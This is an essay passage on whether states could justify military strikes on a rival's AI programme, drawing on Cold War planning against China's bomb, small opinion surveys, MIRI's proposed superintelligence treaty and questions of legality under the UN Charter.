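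They were also badly informed about the target. CIA analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought that a uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule. In fact, the plant had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium that January, and China used uranium in its bomb. Robert Johnson thought a sabotage team from Taiwan might be able to destroy the suspected reactor site at Baotou, but an attack on that site alone would have left the Lanzhou enrichment plant intact.

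An American government planning to attack a Chinese AI project today would face most of the same objections, and China now has nuclear weapons. Washington would also be less likely to find a partner like the one Kennedy sought in 1963. Support from the Soviet Union, the other superpower, could have made that attack look less like an American grab for advantage, but in AI the other leading power is China itself.

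Robert Johnson's calm view of the Chinese bomb has held up well, but we can't apply it directly to superintelligence. His view depended on American forces remaining far stronger than China's, and people who fear superintelligence worry that it could remove that kind of superiority.

### What would citizens say?

There is very little direct evidence of how the public would judge a strike on an AI project. In an informal pilot study, about half of 42 members of an online discussion group imagined being the American president. They read that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China planned to give it control of the armed forces within days or weeks. In the scenario, their advisers unanimously recommended a strike "using all available capabilities", and 38% of these participants authorised the strike.

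That is about 8 of 21 people, who were not a random sample of the public. Even if they had been, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 59%.

Two later studies, with 39 and 40 Americans, asked about cooperation on AI. One included a similar crisis, in which 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, though those figures may represent only about ten people in each group. A large gap would still not be surprising, since Republicans and Democrats also disagreed sharply about the war on Iran.

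Respondents in both later studies agreed strongly that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, averaging above 6 on a seven-point scale. This is weak support for the view that a bid for dominance is itself wrong, because people would probably say the same about almost any powerful technology, and many of those who agreed still refused to authorise a strike.

The crisis scenario also removed most of the doubts a real president would have, by including no dissenting adviser and stating that no further reliable intelligence would arrive in time. It asked whether people would order the attack, not whether they would consider it legitimate if another country did so. No larger survey seems to have put either question to the public, and these small studies provide no evidence about opinion in allied countries or China.

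### Force to uphold an agreement

Robert Johnson suggests that countries might accept force against a state that flouted an arms control treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a comparable proposal for AI in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wanted governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the halt.

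His colleagues have since drafted treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can continue safely. Scher's earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), considered sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible responses to violations. Another version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer it only as an illustration.

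An attacker enforcing an agreement would look less like a competitor trying to overtake its rival, provided it had halted its own work and opened its data centres to inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also argues that building superintelligence with present methods would probably end in catastrophe whoever did it. Other governments could see an attack as protecting the target's own citizens too if they believed this, but otherwise the argument would look like an excuse.

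An international inspectorate could also supply some of the proof that AI cases now lack. It would have a harder job than the IAEA, which can count fuel elements and weigh uranium. Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work. Inspectors might find an undeclared data centre and still disagree about whether anyone was building a superintelligence in it.

A treaty would not automatically make an attack lawful. States' obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, so a group of states can't give itself a general right to bomb others. Members might consent in advance to force on their own territory, but lawyers dispute how far such consent can go. A country that never joined would not be bound by the treaty. Yudkowsky wanted his proposal to cover such countries, but it is hardest to justify against them. A proven breach doesn't create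 a right to attack either, and many lawyers judged Israel's attack of June 2025 illegal despite the IAEA's finding against Iran.

The Security Council could authorise enforcement, but the United States and China can each veto it. Lawful enforcement would therefore be realistic mainly against weaker countries. If either of the two leading AI powers broke the agreement, the other countries would again have to decide for themselves whether to attack.

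The two governments have taken a much smaller step towards managing AI crises. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel gives a worried government a way to ask questions before it acts, though talking can't verify what a laboratory is doing. If the government got no answer, it could more easily argue that it had tried peaceful means first.
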